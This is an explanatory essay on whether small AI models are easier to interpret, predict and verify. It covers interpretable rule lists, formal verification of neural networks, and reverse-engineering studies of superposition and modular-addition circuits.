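# Are Smaller AI Models More Interpretable, Predictable and Robust?

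## The belief and what would count as testing it

Machine-learning models vary enormously in size. A model that predicts whether police will rearrest a released prisoner can consist of three if-then rules. The largest chatbots contain hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers and need a data center to run. Many people who build, buy or regulate these systems believe that smaller models, especially those built for one job, are easier to understand and safer to rely on. This belief affects which model a hospital buys and what kind of AI a government pays for. It combines several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

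### Parameters, training and scale

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. Its designers choose the general form of the calculation but leave many of its numbers, called parameters, to be set by training. Training runs the model on examples, measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. "Model size" here means the number of parameters. Most current models are neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps.

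Developers usually train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large and varied collection. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples, chosen to suit it to a particular job (such as sorting benefit claims) or a particular manner (such as following instructions or refusing dangerous requests). All training after pretraining is called post-training. Developers can also distil a model, which means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. A general model can do many jobs because its pretraining was broad, while a task-specific model does one job, whatever its size. "Scale" refers to the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training, which tend to grow together.

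There is no agreed size limit for a small model. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* puts the limit at about 10 billion parameters for a phone or laptop and about 100 billion for a single server. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025), a position paper from NVIDIA Research, calls a language model small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers one user quickly enough to be practical. In 2025 that included most models under 10 billion parameters. *Smarter, Smaller, Stronger* (Verdadero, Drobnjak et al., 2025), a UNESCO publication on the energy use of AI, describes a model with 8 billion parameters as large. The size needed for a given capability is also falling. According to the World Bank, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024.

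### Who holds the belief, and what they claim

In its strongest form, the belief is that a small model has few enough parts for a person to trace how it arrives at an output. On this view, because the model does one job, testers can try most of the kinds of input it will meet and learn in advance where it goes wrong. Its fewer abilities are also supposed to give attackers less to exploit and users fewer surprises when conditions change. A Computer Weekly opinion piece, *Smaller safer AI models may be key to unlocking business value*, makes a similar argument. It says that companies need transparent systems, that "smaller models naturally suit this demand", and that when one model in a chain of small ones goes wrong, the damage stays contained.

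The more careful advocates claim less than this, and they do not all have size in mind.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for simple models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that courts and hospitals should use models whose reasoning people can follow. The usual alternative is to keep a black box and present a second model, which approximates it, as an explanation. Rudin objects that the approximation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the black box, it could replace it. Even where the outputs match, the approximation can rely on different information. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history without using race, but because race correlates with both, an approximation could attribute a prediction to the person's race.

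Rudin calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained to make it useful to someone or faithful to what experts know about the domain, such as that predicted risk must rise as some quantity rises. For data in tables, she often favours sparse models, those with few terms, because she says people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, but she denies that sparsity helps in every domain. She also thinks secrecy, as well as complexity, can make a model opaque. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a trade secret. It draws on more than 130 factors, but Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could interpret it if its owner published it.

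Belcak and colleagues argue mainly from cost and convenience for using small models in AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in steps by calling other software. They observe that most of an agent's calls to its language model are narrow and repetitive. Serving a model of 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one of 70 to 175 billion, and developers can fine-tune the smaller one in a few hours of processor time. They estimate that specialized small models could reliably take over between 40% and 70% of the language-model calls in three open-source agents. The word "predictable" appears once, between "efficient" and "inexpensive", in a list of what such calls require. The closest they come to arguing for predictability is to say that a model trained on a single output layout should depart from it less often, which matters because the software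 that reads the output needs an exact layout. They don't claim that small models are easier to understand. A later survey, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), also makes small models the default for agents, but it reserves large ones for the hardest calls, including those that require safety-critical judgment, which is nearly the reverse of the popular view.

The World Bank comes closest of the public bodies to stating the belief outright. It urges developing countries to put small AI ahead of large language models, chiefly because small AI is cheap and works where power and internet connections are poor. It also says that a model built for a single task is "easier to trust" because it is simpler to evaluate than a general-purpose one. Because that argument depends on the number of tasks, it doesn't extend to small models that handle many, which the Bank says developers must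 still test broadly for safety. The Bank also concedes that small AI fails more often in unfamiliar settings. It uses the term "small AI" loosely enough to include a mathematics tutor that runs on a large model in the cloud, because pupils reach it by text message on a basic phone.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wants developers to build AI tools for specific problems instead of systems that could replace people. It links unpredictability to the combination of autonomy, generality and competence, and proposes tiers of legal requirements that become stricter as a system becomes strong in more of the three. AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins, is in the same tier as GPT-3, a general language model with 175 billion parameters, because each is strong in only one of them. The tiers do not depend on parameter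 count. The institute also proposes a cap on computing power, meant to stop only the very largest training runs.

### Small, simple and narrow

These advocates recommend different kinds of model. A small model has few parameters, a simple one works in steps a person can follow, and a narrow one does a single task. Most combinations of these properties exist in real systems.

| Example | Parameters | Form | Tasks |
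|---|---|---|---|
| Three-rule list for predicting rearrest | A handful | Simple | One |
| Decision tree with 200 conditions | Hundreds | Simple at each step, too long to take in whole | One |
| Nuru, a phone app that diagnoses crop disease from a photo of a leaf | Few enough for a phone | Neural network | One |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Millions | Neural networks with a search procedure | One |
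| Chatbot that runs on a laptop | A few billion | Neural network | Many |
| Leading commercial chatbot | Hundreds of billions | Neural network | Many |

Anyone can apply Rudin's example rule list without a computer. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The list is small, simple and narrow, so we cannot tell from its virtues which of these properties a buyer should look for.

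The crop app is small and narrow, but nobody can follow the arithmetic that turns pixels into a diagnosis. AlphaGo is large compared with the rule list, but the laptop chatbot that people call small has hundreds of times as many parameters as AlphaGo. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, puts such systems among the least worrying. He considers AlphaGo highly capable but narrow and easy to control, a small language model general but weak, and an auction-bidding program autonomous but able to do little besides bid.

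Narrowness also comes in degrees. A network trained only on Go positions has no other abilities that someone could misuse. A general language model fine-tuned to sort insurance claims may retain much of what it learned in pretraining. Many agents are general models restricted only by written instructions, which leave their other abilities intact.

### What interpretability, predictability and robustness mean

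Interpretability is the extent to which a person can correctly learn why a model gives its outputs. Correctness matters because a false explanation, such as the misleading explanation by race, can still satisfy a reader. A person can work out a rule list's output by hand, a property called simulatability. With a neural network, researchers have to reverse-engineer the computation, and they may recover part of it or none.

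Predictability is how well someone can say in advance what a model will do. It includes whether the same request will get the same answer tomorrow, whether answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, and whether the developers can name the kinds of case on which the model will fail. Knowing the output in advance differs from knowing whether the output will be right. For example, anyone can say what the three-rule list will predict for a 19-year-old man without knowing whether police will arrest him.

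A model is robust if it keeps giving right answers when its inputs change in ways that should not matter, or when it moves to a setting unlike its training data. Sometimes an attacker makes the change on purpose, for instance by altering a few pixels in an image or rewording a forbidden request until a chatbot complies. Often the change is unintended, as when a clinic's lighting differs from that in the training photographs. A model that handles one kind of change may still fail on the other, so each needs its own test.

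### Ways to compare models of different sizes

Testing the belief requires comparing models of different sizes, but such models nearly always differ in some other way too. If the smaller model turns out to be more predictable, that other difference, called a confound, may be the real cause.

To create a family of models, a developer trains the same kind of network several times on the same data and changes only the number of parameters. Any trend across the family then comes from size or from something that changes with size, mainly accuracy. Larger models usually get more answers right, so they may hold up better under disturbance only because they were already better at the task. Researchers can partly correct for this by scoring only the cases that every model got right before the disturbance. The training is still not quite equal, because the same data gives a small network more text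 per parameter than a large one.

Model families that companies release as products give a less controlled comparison of size. Their makers may vary the data between sizes or give the flagship more post-training. Differences in post-training matter a good deal for attacks on chatbots, because post-training teaches a chatbot to refuse. Architecture can also vary. Belcak and colleagues point out that the standard studies of scale hold it constant, while developers of small models increasingly choose a design to suit the size. Distillation complicates the comparison further. The smaller members of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, were trained on text generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, so some of their behavior comes from that model.

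**Models matched on accuracy.** A researcher can pick a small and a large model that score equally well on a task and compare their other properties. Rudin proposes a law based on this comparison, which would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. Matching controls for accuracy but can introduce other differences, because a small model often needs more data, longer training or newer methods to match a large one. A 2022 model and a 2024 model of equal ability differ by two years of progress in all of these. Newer methods can also favor the complex model. Rudin complains that critics compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that simple models are inaccurate. She also objects to comparisons on a frozen dataset, because they leave out the improvement analysts get when they use what they learn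 from a readable model to repair the data and train again.

Two models can have the same average score but make errors that affect different people. The design also cannot be used to compare models on tasks where the small model cannot catch up, and those may be the tasks for which someone wanted a large model.

Comparing a small specialist model with a large generalist is closest to the choice a real buyer makes. Verdadero and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B, a general model from Meta, with smaller models fine-tuned for summarizing, translating or answering questions. They measured the electricity each model used and how close its output came in meaning to a human-written answer. They tested each specialist on two datasets, one that extended its fine-tuning data and another with a slightly different version of the same task, which provided a modest test of robustness.

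The two models in this design differ in size, number of tasks and fine-tuning on the task, and the fine-tuning alone might explain a win for the specialist. To separate these effects, a researcher would also test the large model fine-tuned on the same examples and the small one without any fine-tuning, which makes four models in all. The cause may not matter to a hospital choosing between two finished products, but it should matter to a developer, because if fine-tuning explains the win, the same fine-tuning might make a large model just as dependable.

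## Models small enough to be read or proved in full

The belief that smaller models are more interpretable, predictable and robust is best supported for the smallest models. A person can read all of a very small model, and a computer can sometimes prove what a somewhat larger one will do on every input within stated limits. How much reading or proof helps depends on more than the number of parameters.

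### Models that fit on a page

Four kinds of model are easier to read than most. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. To make a yes-or-no decision, it compares the total with a threshold. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction. A rule list is an ordered series of conditions, and the first one that holds decides the output. An additive model resembles a linear one but has a curve in place of each weight, so predicted risk can stay flat until age 60 and then climb. Because the model only adds the curves' values, a reader can examine the curve for age on its own.

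The three-rule list for rearrest came from CORELS, a program that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) describe in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. A reader applies the list by checking its rules in order until one fits. A 22-year-old woman with five prior offenses doesn't match the first rule, which covers men aged 18 to 20, or the second, which covers people aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors. She matches the third, which covers anyone with more than three priors, so the list predicts arrest. Because people can read the list, they can also easily object to it. For example, it predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no priors, but for a woman of the same age only if she has more than three.

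Rudin gives a linear model that is just as easy to use, a points score for the risk of arrest within three years of release. It adds one point for two or more prior arrests and another for a longer record. It also adds a point each for a prior arrest under a local ordinance and for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and subtracts one for release at 40 or older. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, a total of 1 means 50%, and the maximum of 4 means 95.3%. Each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. Someone released at 20 with one prior arrest, not under a local ordinance, scores 1 and so has a 50% risk.

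Models like these are cheap to run but can be expensive to find. CORELS looks for the list that minimizes

error on the training data + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by removing at least one percentage point of error. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of conditions available, so trying them all could take longer than the age of the universe. CORELS instead discards whole families of lists as soon as it can show that no member could beat the best list so far. It solved the rearrest problem in under a minute and certified that no other list of the same type scores better on the training data. The certificate doesn't extend to new people, for whom accuracy still has to be measured.

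### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Rudin argues that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones when the data come in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. The main example is predicting rearrest. Using records from Broward County, Florida, Angelino and colleagues compared rule lists from CORELS with COMPAS, the commercial risk score. On people left out of training, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, so both were wrong about roughly one person in three. The rule lists also matched the accuracy of random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

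Rudin's theory is that such ties occur because many different models usually fit a limited, noisy dataset about equally well, and the larger that group is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. If the theory is right, ties should be most common on problems like predicting rearrest, which nobody does very well, and rarer where the data determine the answer.

Two of Rudin's other examples fit the pattern. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Reading the results, correcting the data and retraining produced larger gains, and the most accurate final models were sparse. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. One team instead submitted an additive model, without losing accuracy,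 and won a prize. However, much of this evidence comes from projects that Rudin worked on. All of it dates from 2018 or earlier, before researchers began to pretrain neural networks specifically for tables, so it doesn't show how large the gap is today.

A short model is also less exposed to data-entry errors, an advantage that accuracy on a clean dataset doesn't measure. Staff enter the 130 or more COMPAS factors by hand, and Rudin points out that if they mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. If the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. This advantage comes from having few inputs, so a neural network with three inputs would share it.

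The argument is much weaker for images and text, where a single input means little. The brightness of one pixel, for example, is no basis for a useful rule about birds, and Rudin accepts that sparsity makes no sense for such data. Rudin instead proposes a neural network with an extra final layer that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. It might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known clay-colored sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. A reader can see which patches matched and how much each match counted, but a large network still computes the resemblance, so only the last step is readable.

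Analysts can sometimes turn text documents into meaningful columns, as the team did with the free-text repair tickets in the New York data. This works when the output is a prediction about a manhole, but it doesn't provide a way to build a readable model that writes answers to questions.

### What people do with a model they can read

The best-known case of a readable model exposing a danger comes from pneumonia care. In the 1990s, a US research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a program that learned rules from the same kind of data produced a rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment made them less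 likely to die than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients who needed that treatment.

The researchers decided against using the neural network on patients. They could have corrected for asthma, but they could not tell what other similar patterns the network had learned. In 2015, Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model that was about as accurate as the best black boxes. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk. But because asthma had its own term in the sum, doctors could see the mistake before anyone used the model, and could remove or redraw that term without disturbing the rest.

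An experiment suggests that people who use a model's predictions in their daily work get less from seeing inside it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. For some participants, the model used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. For others, it used eight. Within each group, half saw the weights and half saw only a box labeled as the model. All participants saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behavior had to come from how the model was presented.

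The researchers first tested simulatability directly by asking participants to guess what the model would predict. People who saw the weights of the two-input model did best by a wide margin. People who saw all eight weights of the eight-input model did worst, behind even those who saw no weights. A linear model with eight inputs has only nine parameters, eight weights and a constant, but that was already too many for people to benefit from seeing them.

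Understanding the model better did not lead people to trust it more. The researchers measured trust by how closely people's estimates matched the model's, and found no significant difference between those who saw a model with two visible weights and those who saw a black box with eight inputs. Both groups would have made better estimates, on average, by copying the model.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at catching a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it far overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights gave estimates closer to that price than those who could not. The result held in a repeat of the test with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

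Later rounds suggest that overload was the reason. When people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, those shown the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier rounds. When a note on the screen drew attention to the odd layout, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. The participants were members of the public paid a couple of dollars, so a trained appraiser might do better. The contrast with the pneumonia case still makes sense, because doctors auditing a model have time to study each term and know what it should look like, while someone pricing a dozen apartments has to notice the problem in passing.

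### The cost of answering "why"

A person who can't read a model can ask a computer to answer questions about it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how much computation it takes to answer such questions. It treats a model as a function from a list of yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output. In its example, a journal rejects papers automatically, and a rejected author might ask for the smallest set of changes that would get the paper accepted. The author might also ask for the shortest sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of facts about the paper that guarantees rejection whatever its other features are. Or the author might ask how many of the possible papers with certain features the journal would accept, which gives the chance of acceptance.

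The results for three types of model are below. "Fast" means the time needed grows manageably as the model gets larger. "Hard" means no method can keep that growth manageable in the worst cases, unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false. A decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may rejoin.

| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
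| What is the smallest change that flips the output? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these facts guarantee the output? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| How many possible inputs get a yes? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

A linear model adds up its weighted inputs, so changing one input moves the total by a fixed amount, whatever the others are. To find the fewest input changes that flip the output, a computer ranks the inputs by how far each could push the total toward the threshold, then changes them in that order until the total crosses it. In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so no such ranking exists and the computer may have to search through combinations.

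These theorems support the common view that linear models and trees are easier to explain than neural networks, but they are mostly about a model's form, not its size. A neural network with 20 yes-or-no inputs can receive only about a million different inputs, and a laptop can try them all. Computing time becomes a problem as networks grow, so questions about a small network are easier to answer than questions about a large one. For a linear model, finding the smallest change to the input that would alter the output stays easy even with thousands of inputs. Barceló and colleagues proved that depth, one aspect of size, makes some questions harder to answer for networks with many layers than for those with few. They also caution that computing time is only one notion of interpretability, since an answer that a computer finds quickly may still be too long for a person to take in.

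*Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends the comparison to questions of the form "would the answer be the same even if this were different?" and again finds them easier to answer for linear models and decision diagrams than for neural networks. *Hard to Explain* (2024) addresses the problem that explanations can rest on inputs that never occur, such as a paper with no pages. One remedy is to add a second model that recognizes realistic inputs and ask only about those inputs. But if the second model is a neural network, questions about the pair become as hard to answer as questions about a neural network alone, however simple the first model is.

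### How a computer proves what a network will do

Sometimes an engineer only needs to know that a network will never do a particular thing, and doesn't need an explanation of how it works. Testing can't establish this when the inputs are continuous, such as speed or distance, because there are infinitely many values to try. Formal verification covers all of them at once by treating the question as an algebra problem.

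The engineer first writes the requirement as conditions on the inputs and outputs, then writes the network as a set of equations. Most of these are weighted sums. The difficulty comes from the units between the layers, which in many networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on its weighted sum if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A program called a solver then looks for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies all the equations and breaks the requirement. If the solver can show that none exists, the requirement holds for every input in the range.

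*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) illustrates its method with a network small enough to check by hand. The network has one input, x, and two ReLUs. Unit A outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Unit B outputs −x if x is negative and zero otherwise. The network's output is A minus B, which always equals x. Suppose the output must never exceed 1 when x is between 0 and 1. The solver looks for an x in that range that gives an output above 1.

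Each unit is either on or off, and once the solver assumes which, the equations contain only weighted sums, which standard methods handle quickly. Two units give four cases:

- A on, B off: the output is x, which can't exceed 1.
- A on, B on: x must be zero, so the output is zero.
- A off, B off: x must again be zero, and so must the output.
- A off, B on: x can't be positive, which leaves only zero, and the output is zero.

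None of the cases contains a counterexample, so the requirement holds. Each additional unit doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 units has 2 to the power of 300, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case unless the same standard conjecture is false.

In practice a solver can skip most cases. In the example, x is never negative, so B's sum is never positive and the solver can treat B as always off. By the same reasoning it can treat A as always on, which leaves one case instead of four. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, also lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule while it adjusts the numbers. It splits a unit into two cases only when the adjustments fail to make it obey the rule.

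Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters, whereas earlier tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Each takes five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the drone and a nearby aircraft, and chooses advice such as turning or staying on course. Reluplex proved, among other things, that the networks always report "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never report "no conflict" when it is close and on a collision course.

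### How large a network a solver can handle

Solvers have improved a great deal since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, either with a proof or with a counterexample. Checking the collision-avoidance networks is now routine, though some of those checks originally took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 of them with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved that the networks met 139 of the requirements and found counterexamples showing that they violated the other 47.

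The number of parameters is a poor guide to which networks a solver can handle:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Cases settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
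| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The rows differ in difficulty. The transformer and CIFAR-100 tests exclude cases that a basic method could prove, while some of the VGG16 cases change only a single pixel. Even so, the table rules out any simple size limit on what can be proved. Most tools had difficulty with the smallest network in it. Only two settled all 80 of its cases, and PyRAT, which came third overall, settled eight.

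The difficulty of verification depends more on how many units could be either on or off within the range of inputs under study. A change to one pixel leaves most of VGG16's units as they were, so the solver has few cases to consider. One of the competition's tests uses a program called Relusplitter to rewrite a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more units that could be either on or off, and the new version is harder to verify. The kind of arithmetic also matters. Transformers, the design behind current language models, use operations that straight-line pieces can't describe exactly, so the solver has to approximate them.

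Another test used networks of two widths with the same design and training data. For each network, the researchers used α,β-CROWN to try to prove, for each of 10,000 test images, that no small change to the color values would alter the label. With changes of up to 2 steps out of 255, the tool ran out of time on 6.6% of images for the standard network and 14.3% for the wide one. On a different image collection, the figure rose from 2.4% to 4.0%. So a larger network can be harder to prove things about than a smaller one of the same design.

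In the first of those comparisons, the wide network was slightly more accurate on ordinary images (85.4% against 83.5%), but the tool could certify fewer of its answers (60.3% against 66.0%). The images on which the tool ran out of time could account for the whole difference in certified answers, so the wide network may resist small changes just as well, even though the tool could prove it for fewer images.

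Training can matter more than width. When the researchers trained both networks to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the tool ran out of time on only 1.3% of images for either width, even though it had to rule out much larger changes. However, accuracy on ordinary images fell to about 57%. A developer can therefore make a network provable through training, without making it smaller, but the network may make more mistakes.

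These networks are all much smaller than the models behind chatbots. The largest, VGG16, has less than a tenth as many parameters as a language model that runs on a laptop.

### What a proof leaves out

A solver usually works with exact numbers, while a computer running the network rounds them at every step. Near a boundary between two outputs, the rounding can change the result. Ladner and colleagues had to specify exactly which software evaluated the counterexamples, because otherwise some borderline ones would be valid on one machine and not on another.

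Solvers also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, returned 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner returned one. On the transformer test, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, 77 more than the winner. The test can't show whether those proofs are sound, because its designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples. ACT made ten errors elsewhere in the competition. The organizers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

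A correct proof shows only that a network meets the requirement someone wrote down. For the collision-avoidance networks, engineers could state requirements about whole classes of situation, because each of the five inputs has a physical meaning. But if a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network can meet a proven requirement and still give bad advice. Nobody can write down in terms of pixels what makes a picture show a pedestrian, so engineers usually take one photograph at a time and prove that small changes to it do not change the label. Such a proof does not cover any other photograph. Narrow systems can therefore have the advantage of proofs about whole classes of situation, but only if they have a few meaningful inputs as well as a single task. A proof also does not explain how the network reaches its outputs, which researchers can learn only by reverse-engineering it.

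The same difficulty is greater with language. One of the competition's tests concerns chatbots that should admit to being machines when a user asks, or recognize risky medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then sorts the sentences into two classes. To state a requirement, the designers generated rewordings of a sentence and found the smallest box that held all of them in the space of those 30 numbers. The small network had to give the same answer everywhere in the box. The winning tool proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662.

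A counterexample may be a point in the box that no real sentence produces, and a rewording the designers did not think of may fall outside it. The proofs apply only to the small network, so the much larger language model that turns the user's words into numbers remains unverified.

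## Reverse-engineering neural networks of different sizes

Mechanistic interpretability is the reverse-engineering of trained neural networks. A small network has fewer parts to explain, which favors the popular belief that smaller models are more interpretable. But each part may be harder to explain, because the network has to fit more into it.

### Features, circuits and superposition

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. Researchers try to describe the activations in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a picture. They use the term circuit for the parts and connections that together carry out one behavior.

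If every feature had its own unit, a researcher could learn what a unit does by collecting the inputs that activate it. But many units respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) attributes this to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap.

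Suppose a network has to store five features in two dimensions. Each feature is an arrow in a plane, and when the arrows are spaced as evenly as possible, they point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbors. The overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbors and −0.81 for arrows two places apart. To read off a feature, the network measures how far its activations point along that feature's arrow. When only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The network can subtract 0.31 from each and set anything negative to zero, which leaves only feature 1.

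This can fail when two features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Feature 2 lies between them and picks up 0.31 from each, so it reads 0.62. After the subtraction, only feature 2 is left, so the network outputs a feature that is absent and neither of the two that are present.

If each of five features independently appears in a tenth of inputs, two or more appear together only about 8% of the time. If each appears in half of inputs, this happens about 81% of the time. Superposition therefore works better for rare features, and Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks follow this pattern. When features were common, their network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of arrows pointing in opposite directions.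 When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon is hard to interpret one unit at a time. If arrow 1 lies along the first unit's axis, that unit's activation rises for features 1, 2 and 5 and falls for 3 and 4, so no single label fits it. A network with five units could give each feature its own unit, so a researcher would have more units to read but could label each one. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a small network may in effect be a noisy simulation of a larger one.

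This argument favors larger networks only if the number of features stays fixed, and larger networks probably represent more features too. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) measured one case where the number is nearly fixed. It treated each token (a word or word fragment in a language model's vocabulary) as a feature and compared the tokens' vectors in the model's final layer. Across four model families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap between vectors fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. By that rule, the typical overlap before squaring is about 0.04 in a model with 768 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 8,192. Interference shrinks with size, but superposition remains, because the vocabulary is still several times larger than the number of dimensions. The measurement doesn't cover other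 features, whose number may grow as fast as the network does.

It's also hard to define a feature exactly. Elhage and colleagues favor defining it as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admit that this is slightly circular, and it assumes that large networks are the ones that separate features cleanly. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some meaningful features have a more complicated shape than a single direction.

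### Networks that only add

Of all neural networks, researchers have come closest to fully explaining tiny ones trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1. In many of these experiments the numbers wrap at 59, so there are only 3,481 pairs of numbers to add.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known account of the network's method, which later researchers named the Clock. The network places each number on a circle. It then combines the coordinates of two numbers to find the point whose angle is the sum of theirs, using the formula cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. It scores each possible answer by how close its angle is to that sum.

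A single circle barely separates the right answer from the numbers next to it. If the 59 numbers sit on the circle in order, consecutive numbers are only 6 degrees apart, so the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.994. The network therefore uses several circles with different step sizes. If each number sits 17 places after the previous one, consecutive numbers are far apart, but numbers that differ by seven almost coincide, because 7 × 17 places is two full turns plus one place. With a step of 3, numbers that differ by seven are 128 degrees apart. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles. When they replaced parts of it with the corresponding formulas, it worked as well as before and sometimes better.

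Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then trained similar networks and found that many worked differently. The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of two numbers, which a transformer can do through attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in its input. When the researchers held attention constant, they found a method they called the Pizza, in which the network averages the two numbers' points on the circle. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, so the midpoint shows which "slice" the answer is in. But this fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both the center, although the sums differ. Networks make up for this by using extra circles. One network got 33% of sums right using one circle, 91% using three and 100% using six.

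The Clock formula still accounted for about 75% of the variation in that network's outputs, while the Pizza formula accounted for 99%. An analyst who knew only about the Clock formula might have taken the 75% as confirmation that the network used it.

Wider networks needed more attention before they switched from the Pizza to the Clock. Most networks fitted neither description, because they did not place the numbers on circles. Only 34% of the one-layer networks used circles, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the rest for later study. A few extra layers made the understood methods rare, which is evidence for the popular belief that smaller models are more interpretable, at least at this tiny scale.

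Later work disputes whether the Clock and the Pizza are different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out the same, more abstract procedure. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examines the example networks that Zhong and colleagues published, studying all the units with the same step size together. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation in those units' inputs lay in a flat disc, as the Pizza predicts. The paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". If that is right, the best-known full account of a neural network had a central step wrong, even though its formulas could replace parts of the network.

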